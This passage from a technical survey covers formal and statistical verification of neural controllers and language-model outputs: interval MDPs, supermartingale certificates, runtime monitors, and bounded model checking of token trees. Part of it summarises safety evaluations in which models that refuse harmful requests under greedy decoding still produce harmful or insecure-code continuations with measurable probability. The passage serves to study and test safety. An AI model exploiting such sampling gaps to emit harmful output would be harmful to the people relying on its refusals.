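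Storm can compress large models. In the fruit game, a *decision diagram*, which stores repeated patterns only once, represents 44,954 transitions with 946 nodes. Merging states that behave identically removes 95% of the game's states. Neither technique speeds up the slowest part of COOL-MC's work, which is running the network once in every reachable state.

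## Neural controllers with continuous states

A pendulum's state consists of an angle and an angular speed, and a vehicle's state can include its position and speed. These are all real numbers, so COOL-MC would never finish adding states.

The source of the randomness also affects how many states a verifier must consider. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) studies controllers whose only randomness is a fault that, with probability 0.2, makes the system execute a command twice. Each state then has at most two successors, so seven steps from a single starting state produce a small Markov chain of at most 255 states. But a guarantee for every starting angle in a range must cover infinitely many starting states. And if the randomness is a gust of wind that can have any strength, even one step from one state has infinitely many possible outcomes.

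One approach is to group the states into cells and analyze a fixed number of future steps. Another is to find a function of the state that bounds the risk over all future steps.

### Cells and a step limit

Bacci and Parker start from a box of initial states, such as all angles and speeds within certain ranges. They pass ranges instead of single numbers through the network to bound its outputs over the whole box. For example, the taxi network contains the expression relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4). If the fuel level can be any real number from 3 to 5, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the computed range for the difference is −1 to 2. This contains every possible value but is wider than the true range of 0 to 1. The extra width arises because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same fuel level. Cutting the box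 at 4 gives 0 to 1 for the lower half and 0 to 2 for the upper half, and further cuts tighten the result.

Their tool, MOSAIC, splits the box until the network chooses a single action throughout each piece. For each piece, with and without the fault, it computes a new box that contains every possible next state. After k rounds, the boxes form a finite MDP in which faults occur at random and an imaginary opponent chooses which piece of a box the true state is in, because the model no longer records this. The opponent's maximum probability of reaching a box that overlaps the failure states is an upper bound on the controller's probability of failing within k steps.

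Bacci and Parker tried this on a pendulum, with two state variables, and on a pole balanced on a moving cart, with four. They reached a horizon of seven steps on both. The pendulum's MDP grew to about 225,000 states, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes. The cart's MDP had up to 75,000 states, and the analysis took about 30 minutes.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the method to networks that choose their actions at random. The probability of an action can then vary within a cell. For example, if the network's score for *brake* ranges from 1 to 2 across a cell and its score for *accelerate* ranges from 0 to 1, the probability of braking lies between e/(e + e) = 0.5 and e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. The model becomes an interval MDP, in which the opponent also picks each probability from its range. The tool splits cells until no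 range is wider than a chosen limit.

The settings make an enormous difference to the result:

| Task | Steps | Cell shape | Widest range allowed | Merges cells | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangle | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagon | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangle | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagon | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
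| Pendulum | 6 | rectangle | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

In the first task, the agent has to hit a ball often enough to keep it bouncing. The analysis with octagons proves that the agent never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 is due entirely to the imprecision of the rectangles. In the cruise control task, a car must not run into the one ahead. The true risk may be well below 0.031, but the method can't determine this because it gives no lower bound.

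These horizons were typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check in three hours. If the dynamics stretch distances by 50% at each step, a box 0.1 wide becomes 1.7 wide after seven steps. The tool must therefore keep splitting boxes into smaller ones, and the number of boxes multiplies.

Later work also builds interval MDPs, but for other purposes or from other information. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses one to compute a policy that reaches a goal safely within a time limit, instead of checking a finished network. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers systems whose noise distribution is unknown. It estimates the intervals from sampled trajectories, so they are correct only with a stated probability.

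### A function that falls on average

We can check an upper bound on the warehouse robot's risk by comparing each state's number with the average over its next states. The same check works with continuous states if a formula replaces the list of numbers. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is at most its present value. A *supermartingale certificate* is a function V of the state whose value is a supermartingale as the system runs.

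Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use certificates for *reach-avoid* properties, which require the system to reach a goal before it enters an unsafe state. To prove that this happens with probability at least 0.99, V must satisfy four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
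- V is at least 100 in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the goal where V is below 100, the expected value of V after one step is lower than V by at least some fixed ε > 0.

For a general probability ρ, 1/(1 − ρ) replaces 100.

Suppose a car is x metres from the middle of its lane. At each step, the controller halves this distance, and then a gust moves the car sideways by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The car starts within 0.3 metres of the middle, its goal is to get within 0.2 metres, and it is unsafe at 3 metres or more. The expected value of x² after one step is x²/4 + 0.01. Let V(x) = x²/0.09, which is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in the unsafe region. Outside the goal, V falls by at least 0.22 per step on average. The car therefore reaches its goal safely with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution of the gusts.

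The proof uses *Ville's inequality*, by which a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. Suppose we freeze the value of V once the car reaches the goal or V reaches 100. The frozen value never rises on average, so its expectation stays at or below 1. Let p be the probability that it has reached 100 by a given step. Since V is never negative, the expectation at that step is at least 100p, so p is at most 1/100. This bound is the same for every number of steps, so it also holds over an unbounded horizon.

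With probability 1, the car also eventually succeeds or fails, and then freezes. V starts at 1 or less, falls by at least 0.22 per step on average and can't go below 0, so the expected time until the car freezes is at most about 4.5 steps. With probability at least 99%, it freezes at the goal.

The guarantee holds only until the car reaches the goal. In the middle of the lane V is 0, and the next gust can only raise it, so the fourth condition fails there. If the gusts follow a bell curve, no other function would fix this, because the gusts have no maximum strength and a car that drives forever eventually leaves its lane with probability 1, although the expected wait is astronomically long. One can still certify a limited number of steps. V never rises by more than 0.112 per step on average, so V plus 0.112 for each remaining step is a supermartingale. For 100 steps it starts at 12.2 or less,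 which limits the risk of leaving the lane within those steps to 12.2%. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) develops such certificates, which depend on time as well as state, for systems with polynomial dynamics over finite and infinite horizons.

### Training the certificate

A certificate removes the need to build a finite model. The hard part is finding a certificate, as Abate (2025) points out in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. Few real systems have one as simple as x²/0.09, so researchers train V as a neural network.

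Badings and colleagues do this with a loop of two programs. The *learner* starts from a policy that came out of ordinary reinforcement learning. It trains V on random states, with a penalty wherever V breaks a condition. The *verifier* then has to establish that V meets the conditions at every state, including the infinitely many that the learner never saw. It lays a grid over the state space and computes the range of V in each cell with the same interval arithmetic as before. For the expected fall, it calculates an upper bound at the centre of the cell and demands a safety margin:

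expected next V at the centre < lowest V in the cell − τ·K.

Here τ is the cell size, and K limits how fast the next value of V can change as the state moves. K comes from *Lipschitz constants*. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance.

If a cell fails the test only because the margin is too large, the verifier splits the cell and tries again. If V violates a condition at the cell's centre, a finer grid won't help, so the verifier sends such points back to the learner as counterexamples and training resumes. The loop ends when every cell passes. The learner may also change the policy during training, so the certified controller isn't necessarily the one the user supplied.

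High guarantees are expensive because V must climb from 1 to 1/(1 − ρ) between the starting states and the unsafe ones. In the lane example, these are 2.7 metres apart:

| Guarantee | V in unsafe states | Smallest possible L for V | Smallest possible L for log V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 37 | 1.7 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 3,703 | 3.4 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | 370,370 | 5.1 |

A large L requires a large margin or very small cells. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V. In an example with a 99.99% guarantee, this allows cells more than 60 times wider in each dimension. They also found a way to calculate tighter Lipschitz constants for neural networks, since computing the smallest one exactly is intractable. For one tiny network, their bound is 4, while the older method gives 10. With both improvements, they verified guarantees as high as 99.9999%.

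Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, put the check inside the training. Their penalty measures the worst possible violation anywhere in each cell instead of the violation at sampled points, so V is a valid certificate as soon as the penalty reaches zero. They work in continuous time, where noise acts on the system at every instant. All the results below guarantee a probability of at least 95%:

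| System | State variables | What they trained | Time | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | certificate | 14 seconds | 607 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | certificate | 11 minutes | 7,319 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | certificate | 71 minutes | 61,228 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | certificate | 32 hours | 342,208 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | certificate and controller | 5 minutes | 3,944 |
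| Lorenz system | 3 | certificate and controller | 4 hours | 68,502 |
| XV-15 aircraft | 3 | certificate and controller | 23 hours | 167,411 |

Geometric Brownian motion is a standard random process that can have any number of variables, so it is useful for testing how a method scales. A competing method, which trains V first and checks it afterwards, ran out of memory at three variables. The controller for the XV-15, a NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, had to take it from near-hover into forward flight. Each controller in the last three rows succeeded in every simulated run, so 95% is probably conservative.

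For ten variables, Kong and colleagues checked V at a million random states instead of using cells. This took 94 seconds and produced a bound of 99.9994%. However, their theorem only shows, with very high confidence, that V meets the requirements outside some region that random sampling would hit at most 0.013% of the time. The bound may be wrong if V fails inside that region, which could lie across the controller's usual route despite being so small.

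### Certificates for other properties

Reach-avoid properties can't express a requirement such as "return to the charger again and again". That requirement is an *ω-regular* property, meaning a property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. The class includes all of linear temporal logic. Until 2025, certificates for the whole class could prove only that a property holds with probability 1.

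Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, split the task between two functions. One bounds the probability that the system ever leaves some region. The other shows that if the system stays there, it satisfies the property with probability 1. In their example, a gambler starts with 10 coins, wins a coin with probability 0.51 and loses one with probability 0.49, and so goes broke with probability 0.67. If the region is all fortunes below 50 coins, the gambler leaves it with probability 0.38 and otherwise is certain to go broke, which proves that the probability of going broke is at least 0.62. Raising the limit to 100 coins improves this bound to 0.664.

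*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the system with an automaton that tracks the property and defines a single certificate on the pair. Both papers automate the search for polynomial certificates. Henzinger and colleagues tested their method on random walks, which are much simpler than a neural controller.

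A certificate method is *complete* if every system that has the property also has a certificate. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) proves completeness for all ω-regular properties that hold with probability 1 in systems with countably many states. If a property holds with a probability below 1, there is a certificate for every lower bound strictly below the true probability. Much of the proof also covers continuous states, but the proof relies on a complete method for showing that a system eventually reaches a region, and such methods are known only for countable state spaces.

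### When the search finds nothing

Completeness means only that a suitable function exists, which does not make verification decidable. The function used in the proof may be of no practical use. In the paper by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, for example, V(s) is the probability of leaving the region from state s, and anyone who could write that down would already know the answer to the verification question.

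The two-counter machines from the undecidability proof show that the obstacle is fundamental. A machine's state consists of its place in the program and two whole numbers, so the states can be numbered. Treat halting as the bad event, and let V be 1 in every state from which the machine eventually halts and 0 in every other state. V never rises and is 0 at the start of every machine that runs forever, so every safe machine has a certificate. Suppose some program could check a written certificate for every safe machine. Then one could solve the halting problem by running a machine while checking every possible text as a certificate, because one of the two processes would always finish. Therefore, whatever program does the checking, some safe machines have no certificate that it can check.

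A search can also fail for a simpler reason, such as too narrow a choice of functions. In the lane example, no quadratic V can prove more than 99%, because a quadratic that is never negative and at most 1 within 0.3 metres of the middle can't exceed 100 on both edges of the lane. A search among quadratics for a 99.99% certificate would therefore fail even for an excellent controller. If the gusts follow a bell curve, V(x) = (x/0.3)⁴ meets all the conditions and proves 99.99%. A search for a neural certificate may fail because the network is too small, the grid is too coarse or training is stuck, and the verifier's counterexamples refute only the current V. Kong and colleagues' program returns "UNSAT" when it reaches its computing limit, although in logic the term means that no solution exists.

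Showing that a controller is unsafe requires separate evidence, such as a certificate for the negation of the safety property. The negation of an ω-regular property is also ω-regular, so Abate, Giacobbe and Roy can calculate upper as well as lower bounds on the probability that such a property holds.

Reinforcement learning may supply good candidates for V. Many training methods estimate a *value function*, the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step it spends at its goal, and each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by 10%. The value is then 10 at the goal, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, a function that falls as the agent approaches the goal. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that this construction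 gives valid certificates for ω-regular properties under suitable rewards. The policy must already satisfy the property with probability 1, and its average time to make progress must be bounded. The theorem covers continuous states, but the experiments used a small grid world with exact value functions. A trained value network is only an approximation, so it would still have to pass the verifier's check.

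### Watching a certificate in operation

A certificate is proved only for the model, so V may no longer fall on average if the real wind is stronger than the modelled wind. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that watches for this while the system runs. A single rise in V is weak evidence of a problem, because V has to fall only on average. The monitor therefore bets imaginary money on V rising too much, starting with a wealth of 1 and raising an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. As long as the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make money on average, so the wealth is itself a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/20.

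In one of their examples, a robot climbs towards a target and slips back at each step with probability 1/4. Suppose the monitor always stakes half its wealth. A slip then multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a step forward multiplies it by 0.875, so the expected multiplier is exactly 1. If ice raises the chance of slipping to 1/2, the wealth typically grows by about 10% per step, going from 1 to 20 in about 32 steps.

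Giacobbe and colleagues tested three strategies on systems whose behaviour they had altered. The most successful strategy bases its bets on what happened earlier in nearby states, which helps when V violates the certificate's conditions in only part of the state space. On three conventional control systems, it raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for a strategy that weights all past observations equally. On 16 neural controllers with certificates from Badings and colleagues' work, the figures were 43.1% and about 11%. Small changes are hard to detect. When the researchers weakened one controller's commands by 5%, the certificate was invalid throughout every run, but each strategy failed to detect this in more than half the runs. At 20%, all three strategies detected the change in every run.

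## Checking language-model output up to a length limit

When language models chose the moves in Frozen Lake, the chain's states were positions on the ice, and someone first had to describe the ice in PRISM. Checking only the text a model will write in reply to a given prompt doesn't require a model of the environment, because the network supplies every probability.

A language model generates text one *token* at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The *vocabulary* is the set of tokens the model can output. In one *forward pass*, the network takes the prompt and the text so far as input and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It stops when it draws an end token or reaches a limit of L tokens.

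### The tree of prefixes

This process is a Markov chain whose states are *prefixes*, the text written so far. The chain moves from "The robot" to "The robot lifts" with the probability the network gives "lifts" after "The robot". Each step makes the prefix longer, so the chain has no loops, and the length limit makes it finite. It forms a tree with the prompt at the root and the complete outputs as leaves.

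The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities along its branch, and the probability of a bad output is the sum of these products over all bad leaves. One pass from the leaves back to the root computes this sum without solving any equations. Every PCTL question about the output is therefore decidable if a program can decide whether a given text is bad. This program, called an *oracle*, may be a list of forbidden words, a code scanner or another neural network.

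Checking is difficult because a vocabulary of V tokens and a length limit of L give up to V^L leaves. Modern models have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, *BEAVER*), so five tokens allow about 8 × 10^25 outputs and twenty allow more than 10^103. Without a length limit the chain would still be finite, because a model can read only a fixed number of tokens at once. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and puts the number of possible transitions for GPT-3, a model from 2020, at about 10^9632.

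Most of these outputs almost never occur. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measure a model's *branching factor* B, the number of equally likely choices per step that would produce the same overall uncertainty. The likely part of the tree has about B^L leaves, compared with V^L in the full tree. Training a model to follow instructions and behave safely typically reduces B by a factor of two to five. At the start of an output, B can fall from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, that drop reduces the number of typical outputs from about 250,000 to two or three. The number still grows exponentially with length, reaching about 80 million at 100 tokens if B stays at 1.2.

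The branching factor also gives little information about unlikely outputs, which matter most for rare harms. Networks normally give every token a positive probability, so a model that samples from its full distribution can in principle write any text that fits within the limit. Any claim that the model never writes a particular text of that length is then false, and a certifier has to determine how small the text's probability is.

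### Keeping only the likely tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduces LLMCHECKER, a tool that builds only the likely part of the tree. At each prefix, it keeps tokens from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has kept k of them. It sends the remaining probability to a terminal state. If the likeliest tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, then with α = 0.8 it keeps all three and sends the other 0.15 to the terminal state. If k = 2, it keeps only the first two and sends 0.25 there.

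The user supplies a function that gives each text a number, such as a count of gendered words or a sentiment score. Storm then computes the probability that a property of that number holds. In one test, the models continued "The player won because" by five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15, and the function recorded whether the text leaned towards men or women:

| Model | States | Time | Leans male | Leans female |
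|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 94 | 7 seconds | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Gemma 2B | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.0020 | 0.0001 |
| Genstruct 7B | 28,528 | 55 minutes | 0.0224 | 0.0011 |
| Llama 2 7B | 188,108 | 9 hours | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Mistral 7B | 255,085 | 13 hours | 0.0365 | 0.0030 |

The states and times are for the male-leaning query. Another test used the opening words of the novel *Lolita*. The probability that the continuation scored above 90 for similarity to the original was 0.33 for Gemma 7B and 0.06 for Gemma 2B.

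Each positive value is a lower bound on the model's true probability, because every branch in the chain is one the real model can take, with its original probability. Mistral's chance of a male-leaning continuation is therefore at least 0.0365. The zeros are much weaker evidence, because the tool doesn't examine every branch. If k never cuts the list short, each step keeps at least a share α of the probability, so L steps keep at least α^L, which here is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. As much as 0.67 of the probability may lie in branches the tool never examined, so Llama's true probability of female-leaning text could be as high as 0.67 despite the reported 0.0000. When k does cut the list short, the share kept can fall below 0.33.

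A higher α helps, but the loss compounds with length. This table gives the smallest share of the probability that the tool could have examined:

| α | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Gross and colleagues also varied k for Gemma 2B over two tokens, with α = 0.9. Raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the probability of male-leaning text from 0.004 to 0.005. Even the larger chain may omit up to 0.19 of the total probability.

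Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) state the α^L floor and the condition on k in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, and apply the same pruning to 100 harmful requests. Four open-weight models refused every request when the software always took the most likely token. But the explored branches contained harmful continuations, with a probability between 0.002 and 0.211 depending on the model. A tester who looked only at those refusals would have rated the four models equally safe. These probabilities are also lower bounds, so a value of 0.002 doesn't show that a model is safe.

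### Bracketing the true probability

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) turn the discarded probability into part of the answer in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. Their tool sends every branch to one of four *sinks*, states that the chain never leaves:

| Sink | What ends there |
|---|---|
| Success | complete, well-formed outputs |
| Low probability | tokens with a probability below 0.5%, and prefixes with a total probability below 0.0001 |
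| Invalid | prefixes that break the rules of the output format |
| Truncated | outputs that have not ended after 20 tokens |

The tool never rescales the probabilities it keeps, so the four sinks add up to 1. Let M be the real model, D the pruned chain and φ a property that only a complete, well-formed output can have. The paper's main theorem is

P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(low probability) + P_D(invalid) + P_D(truncated).

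The lower bound holds because every branch in D is a real branch of M. The upper bound is the worst case, in which everything D left out would have satisfied φ. The "invalid" term can be dropped if no continuation can turn a malformed prefix in that sink into a well-formed output.

Suppose a manufacturing plan must begin with a shaping operation such as milling. A model begins with *mill* with probability 0.9 and with *grind* with probability 0.07, and it spreads the other 0.03 over tokens below the threshold. After *mill*, it ends the plan with probability 0.98 and spreads the rest over such tokens. After *grind*, it always ends the plan. The chain produces a correct plan with probability 0.882, produces a wrong one with probability 0.07, and enters the low-probability sink with probability 0.048. The true probability of a correct plan is therefore between 0.882 and 0.93, and that of a wrong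 plan is between 0.07 and 0.118.

To narrow the interval, the tool ranks each discarded token by the probability of reaching its prefix times the probability of the token given that prefix. It reopens the highest-ranked tokens, adds their subtrees to the chain and runs the model checker again. It repeats this until the probability of reaching the low-probability sink is small enough or it reaches its round limit.

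If the chain contains a violation, the tool also finds the most probable one. It gives each transition with probability p a length of −log p, so that adding lengths corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and then runs a standard shortest-path algorithm. This gives an engineer a specific bad output to read, along with its probability.

The analysis so far applies to one input. For a set of inputs, the tool reports *coverage*, the fraction of inputs whose lower bound for φ is at least a chosen threshold θ. Because no lower bound exceeds the true probability of φ, coverage never exceeds the fraction of inputs whose true probability is at least θ.

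### A planner with perfect test accuracy

The first study tests a small published model that plans how to manufacture a part. The model uses the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. Its input describes a part by six features, such as shape, surface finish and batch size, which allows 7,840 different parts, and its output is a sequence of operations. By manufacturing convention, each sequence needs exactly one shaping operation, followed by any secondary operations and then any finishing ones.

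The model exists in eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of the data. Spieker and colleagues built a chain for every test input of every version, 37,554 in all. Accuracy here means that the model reproduces the reference output exactly when it always takes the likeliest token. The last column is the coverage for correct order with θ = 0.9:

| Share of data used for training | Accuracy | Success sink | Low-probability sink | Coverage |
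|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0.863 | 0 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 0.155 | 0.252 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 0.093 | 0.576 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 0.051 | 0.971 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.968 | 0.032 | 1 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 0.026 | 1 |

The last four versions are indistinguishable by accuracy, but their chains differ. On average, the version trained on 15% of the data assigns 9.3% of its probability to outputs the tool didn't examine, compared with 2.6% for the version trained on 70%. A user who samples from the model will sometimes receive such an output.

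For the version trained on 1% of the data, the most probable ordering error the tool found starts with five-axis grinding, a finishing operation, before any shaping, and has a probability of 0.0035. For versions trained on 10% or more, the explored branches contain no ordering errors. But the theorem gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of an error, as it does for a success, so for the version trained on 70%, the true average probability of a misordered plan is between 0 and 0.026.

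On 50 inputs, five rounds of refinement reduced the median low-probability sink only slightly, from 0.027 to 0.021. Lowering the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% left about 0.019 unexamined, and also allowing much less likely prefixes didn't remove this remainder. Spieker and colleagues attribute it to valid alternative plans that are each very unlikely. That is plausible for a well-trained model, but the chain can't be used to confirm it because it leaves out those branches.

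The results also depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. For the versions trained on 30% and 70% of the data, coverage stayed at or above 0.97 at temperatures up to 1 but dropped sharply at 1.3.

A user can also use the order rule as a filter, by drawing several plans and keeping one that passes. If a single draw passes with probability P, at least one of N draws passes with probability 1 − (1 − P)^N. For the version trained on 1%, ten draws at temperature 0.5 produced a correctly ordered plan for nearly every part. Those ten draws included the reference plan only 56% of the time, so the filter guarantees correct order but not a match with the reference plan.

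### A molecule generator

In the second study, Spieker and colleagues used a model with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. It writes molecules in SMILES, a notation in which CCO stands for ethanol. They gave it 200 short prompts, such as C or CC, and used the chemistry program RDKit as the oracle. The chains averaged 13,150 states, and the largest had 37,397. Building a chain took eight minutes on average and checking it took 43 seconds, whereas the planner's chains had taken less than a second.

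For 90 of the prompts, the chain contained at least one chemically valid molecule. On these prompts, the success sink held 0.248 of the probability on average, but only 0.084 belonged to valid molecules. About two thirds of the probability of complete outputs went to strings that look like molecules but are chemically invalid.

The other 0.752 went to the remaining sinks, so by the theorem the average probability of a valid molecule lies between 0.084 and about 0.84. The tool found no valid molecule for the other 110 prompts, but the model may still be able to produce one.

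The paper's averages suggest that outputs cut off after 20 tokens account for little of the gap, although the paper attributes most of it to them and says a longer limit or refinement should help. The truncated sink held 0.018 on average over all 200 prompts, which can account for at most 0.04 of the 0.752. Most of the missing probability must have gone to rare tokens or malformed strings, and a longer limit would not recover it.

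### What a bound of one in a million would take

A check that leaves 2.6% of the probability unexamined can't certify a violation bound below 2.6%, even if it finds no violations. A factory that drew 1,000 plans a day from the best planner could rule out an average of more than 26 misordered plans a day, but not an average of 20. If the violation probability were one in a million, the factory could expect one misordered plan about every three years.

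To certify one in a million over 20 tokens, a tool may discard only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the probability per step. Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments give an idea of the cost. Their tool, BEAVER, also computes sound lower and upper bounds, but it always expands the most probable unresolved prefix next. They prove that no method that expands one prefix per forward pass can resolve everything above a given probability with fewer passes. For Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, they measured how much stayed unresolved when it completed code with up to 32 tokens:

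| Explores prefixes more likely than | Forward passes per prompt | Probability left unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 |

Each row takes about 5.3 times as many forward passes as the one before and leaves about 62% as much unresolved. If this trend continued, reducing the unresolved share to one in a million would take another 25 rows and about 10^22 forward passes for a single prompt, or more than a trillion years at the study's speed of roughly 240 passes a second. Three measurements can't support a precise forecast so far outside their range, but the trend would have to change enormously to make such a bound practical.

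BEAVER often cannot determine whether even a much weaker bound holds. It classed a prompt as safe if it could prove that the probability of insecure code was at most 10%, and as risky if it could prove that the probability was above 10%. It left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts undecided for each of five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

It is easier to prove that a rare harm can occur. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree of possible outputs for harmful ones, using the network's internal activity to guess which branches are likely to contain them. A bad guess wastes time but can't make the result wrong, because they add up only the probabilities of harmful outputs they have found. For outputs of up to 128 tokens, they proved positive lower bounds on the probability of harm where ordinary sampling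 with the same budget had found no harmful outputs. Most of these bounds were far below one in a million. The method can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. The practical way to get upper bounds on rare harms is to use sampling and accept a stated chance of error. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) develops a more efficient way to estimate the probabilities of such harms.

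A developer can also make a model easier to verify by changing its sampler. Many systems already draw only from the most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities. The other tokens then have a probability of exactly zero, so the tree can omit them without losing any probability. When Wadhwa and colleagues checked Qwen3 4B with a temperature of 0.7 and at most 20 candidate tokens per step, the unresolved probability on the code task fell from 0.248 to 0.011, and the number of undecided prompts fell from 144 to 9 out of 300. If the system always picks the most likely token, the tree has a single branch and no probability is unresolved.

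With the stricter sampler, the number of risky prompts stayed about the same, but many undecided prompts turned out to be safe. The result covers only that sampler, and anyone who downloads the weights can choose another.

### Longer outputs and other prompts

Twenty tokens are about 15 English words. A detailed answer may have 1,000 tokens, and an agent that works on a programming task for hours can write hundreds of thousands. If a check loses 0.1% of the remaining probability at each token, it loses 2% over 20 tokens, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99.99% over 10,000. An agent also reads files, web pages and the results of its own commands. A tree grown from one prompt doesn't include these inputs because they don't come from the network, so the certifier again needs a model of the world.

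For models that reason at length before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sample the reasoning and then compute probability bounds for the short answer that follows it. With one reasoning model, the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check in 164 samples, but in 80 of these BEAVER proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of being insecure. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped just before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer added that line. The bounds hold only for the sampled reasoning, so another sample for the same prompt may lead to a different verdict.

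Every result in this section also applies only to the prompts that the researchers checked. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in their test sentence with near-synonyms such as "athlete" and "contestant", the probability of male-leaning text changed markedly. The planner is unusual because it has only 7,840 possible inputs, so a certifier could check them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has more than 10^51 possible ten-token prompts.

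The probabilities can vary slightly between runs of the same network on the same hardware. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same check, between 3 and 6 of the 300 prompts changed category.

For a larger set of prompts, one can check a random sample and generalise from it. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 300 of 4,096 prompts that combine a coding request with instructions pressing for an insecure answer. They conclude with 95% confidence that at least 46% of the 4,096 are risky for Llama 3.3 70B. The bounds for each sampled prompt come from its tree, but the 46% figure is a statistical inference from the sample.

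## Statistical model checking and models learned from samples

Checking the tree of a language model's possible outputs leaves too much probability unexamined to rule out a one-in-a-million harm. In *statistical model checking*, a tester instead runs the policy many times independently and counts the runs that violate the property, stopping when there are enough runs to meet a chosen error bound. This requires a way to run the policy in its environment and a program that decides whether a finished run violated the property.

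### How many runs are enough

Let p be the true probability of a bad run and p̂ the share of bad runs among n. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far p̂ is likely to stray from p. To derive it, let X be 1 for a bad run and 0 for a good one, and take any λ > 0. The estimate is too high by ε or more exactly when the product of e^(λ(X − p)) over all n runs is at least e^(λnε). A quantity that is never negative and has mean m reaches c with probability at most m/c. Since the runs are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so

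P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ (mean of e^(λ(X − p)))ⁿ / e^(λnε) ≤ e^(nλ²/8 − λnε).

The last step holds because the mean for a single run is at most e^(λ²/8). The bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same bound applies to estimates that are too low by ε or more. The total chance of error is therefore at most δ if 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, which gives the formula from the first section:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

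For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is 18,445 runs.

Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval instead, which uses the exact distribution of the number of bad runs. It needs about 9,700 runs to reach the same precision in its worst case, when half the runs are bad. But the interval errs more often than its stated rate if a tester recomputes it after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. The interval is narrower when the observed share of bad runs is near 0 or 1, so the tester tends to stop when chance has pushed the share toward one of those extremes.

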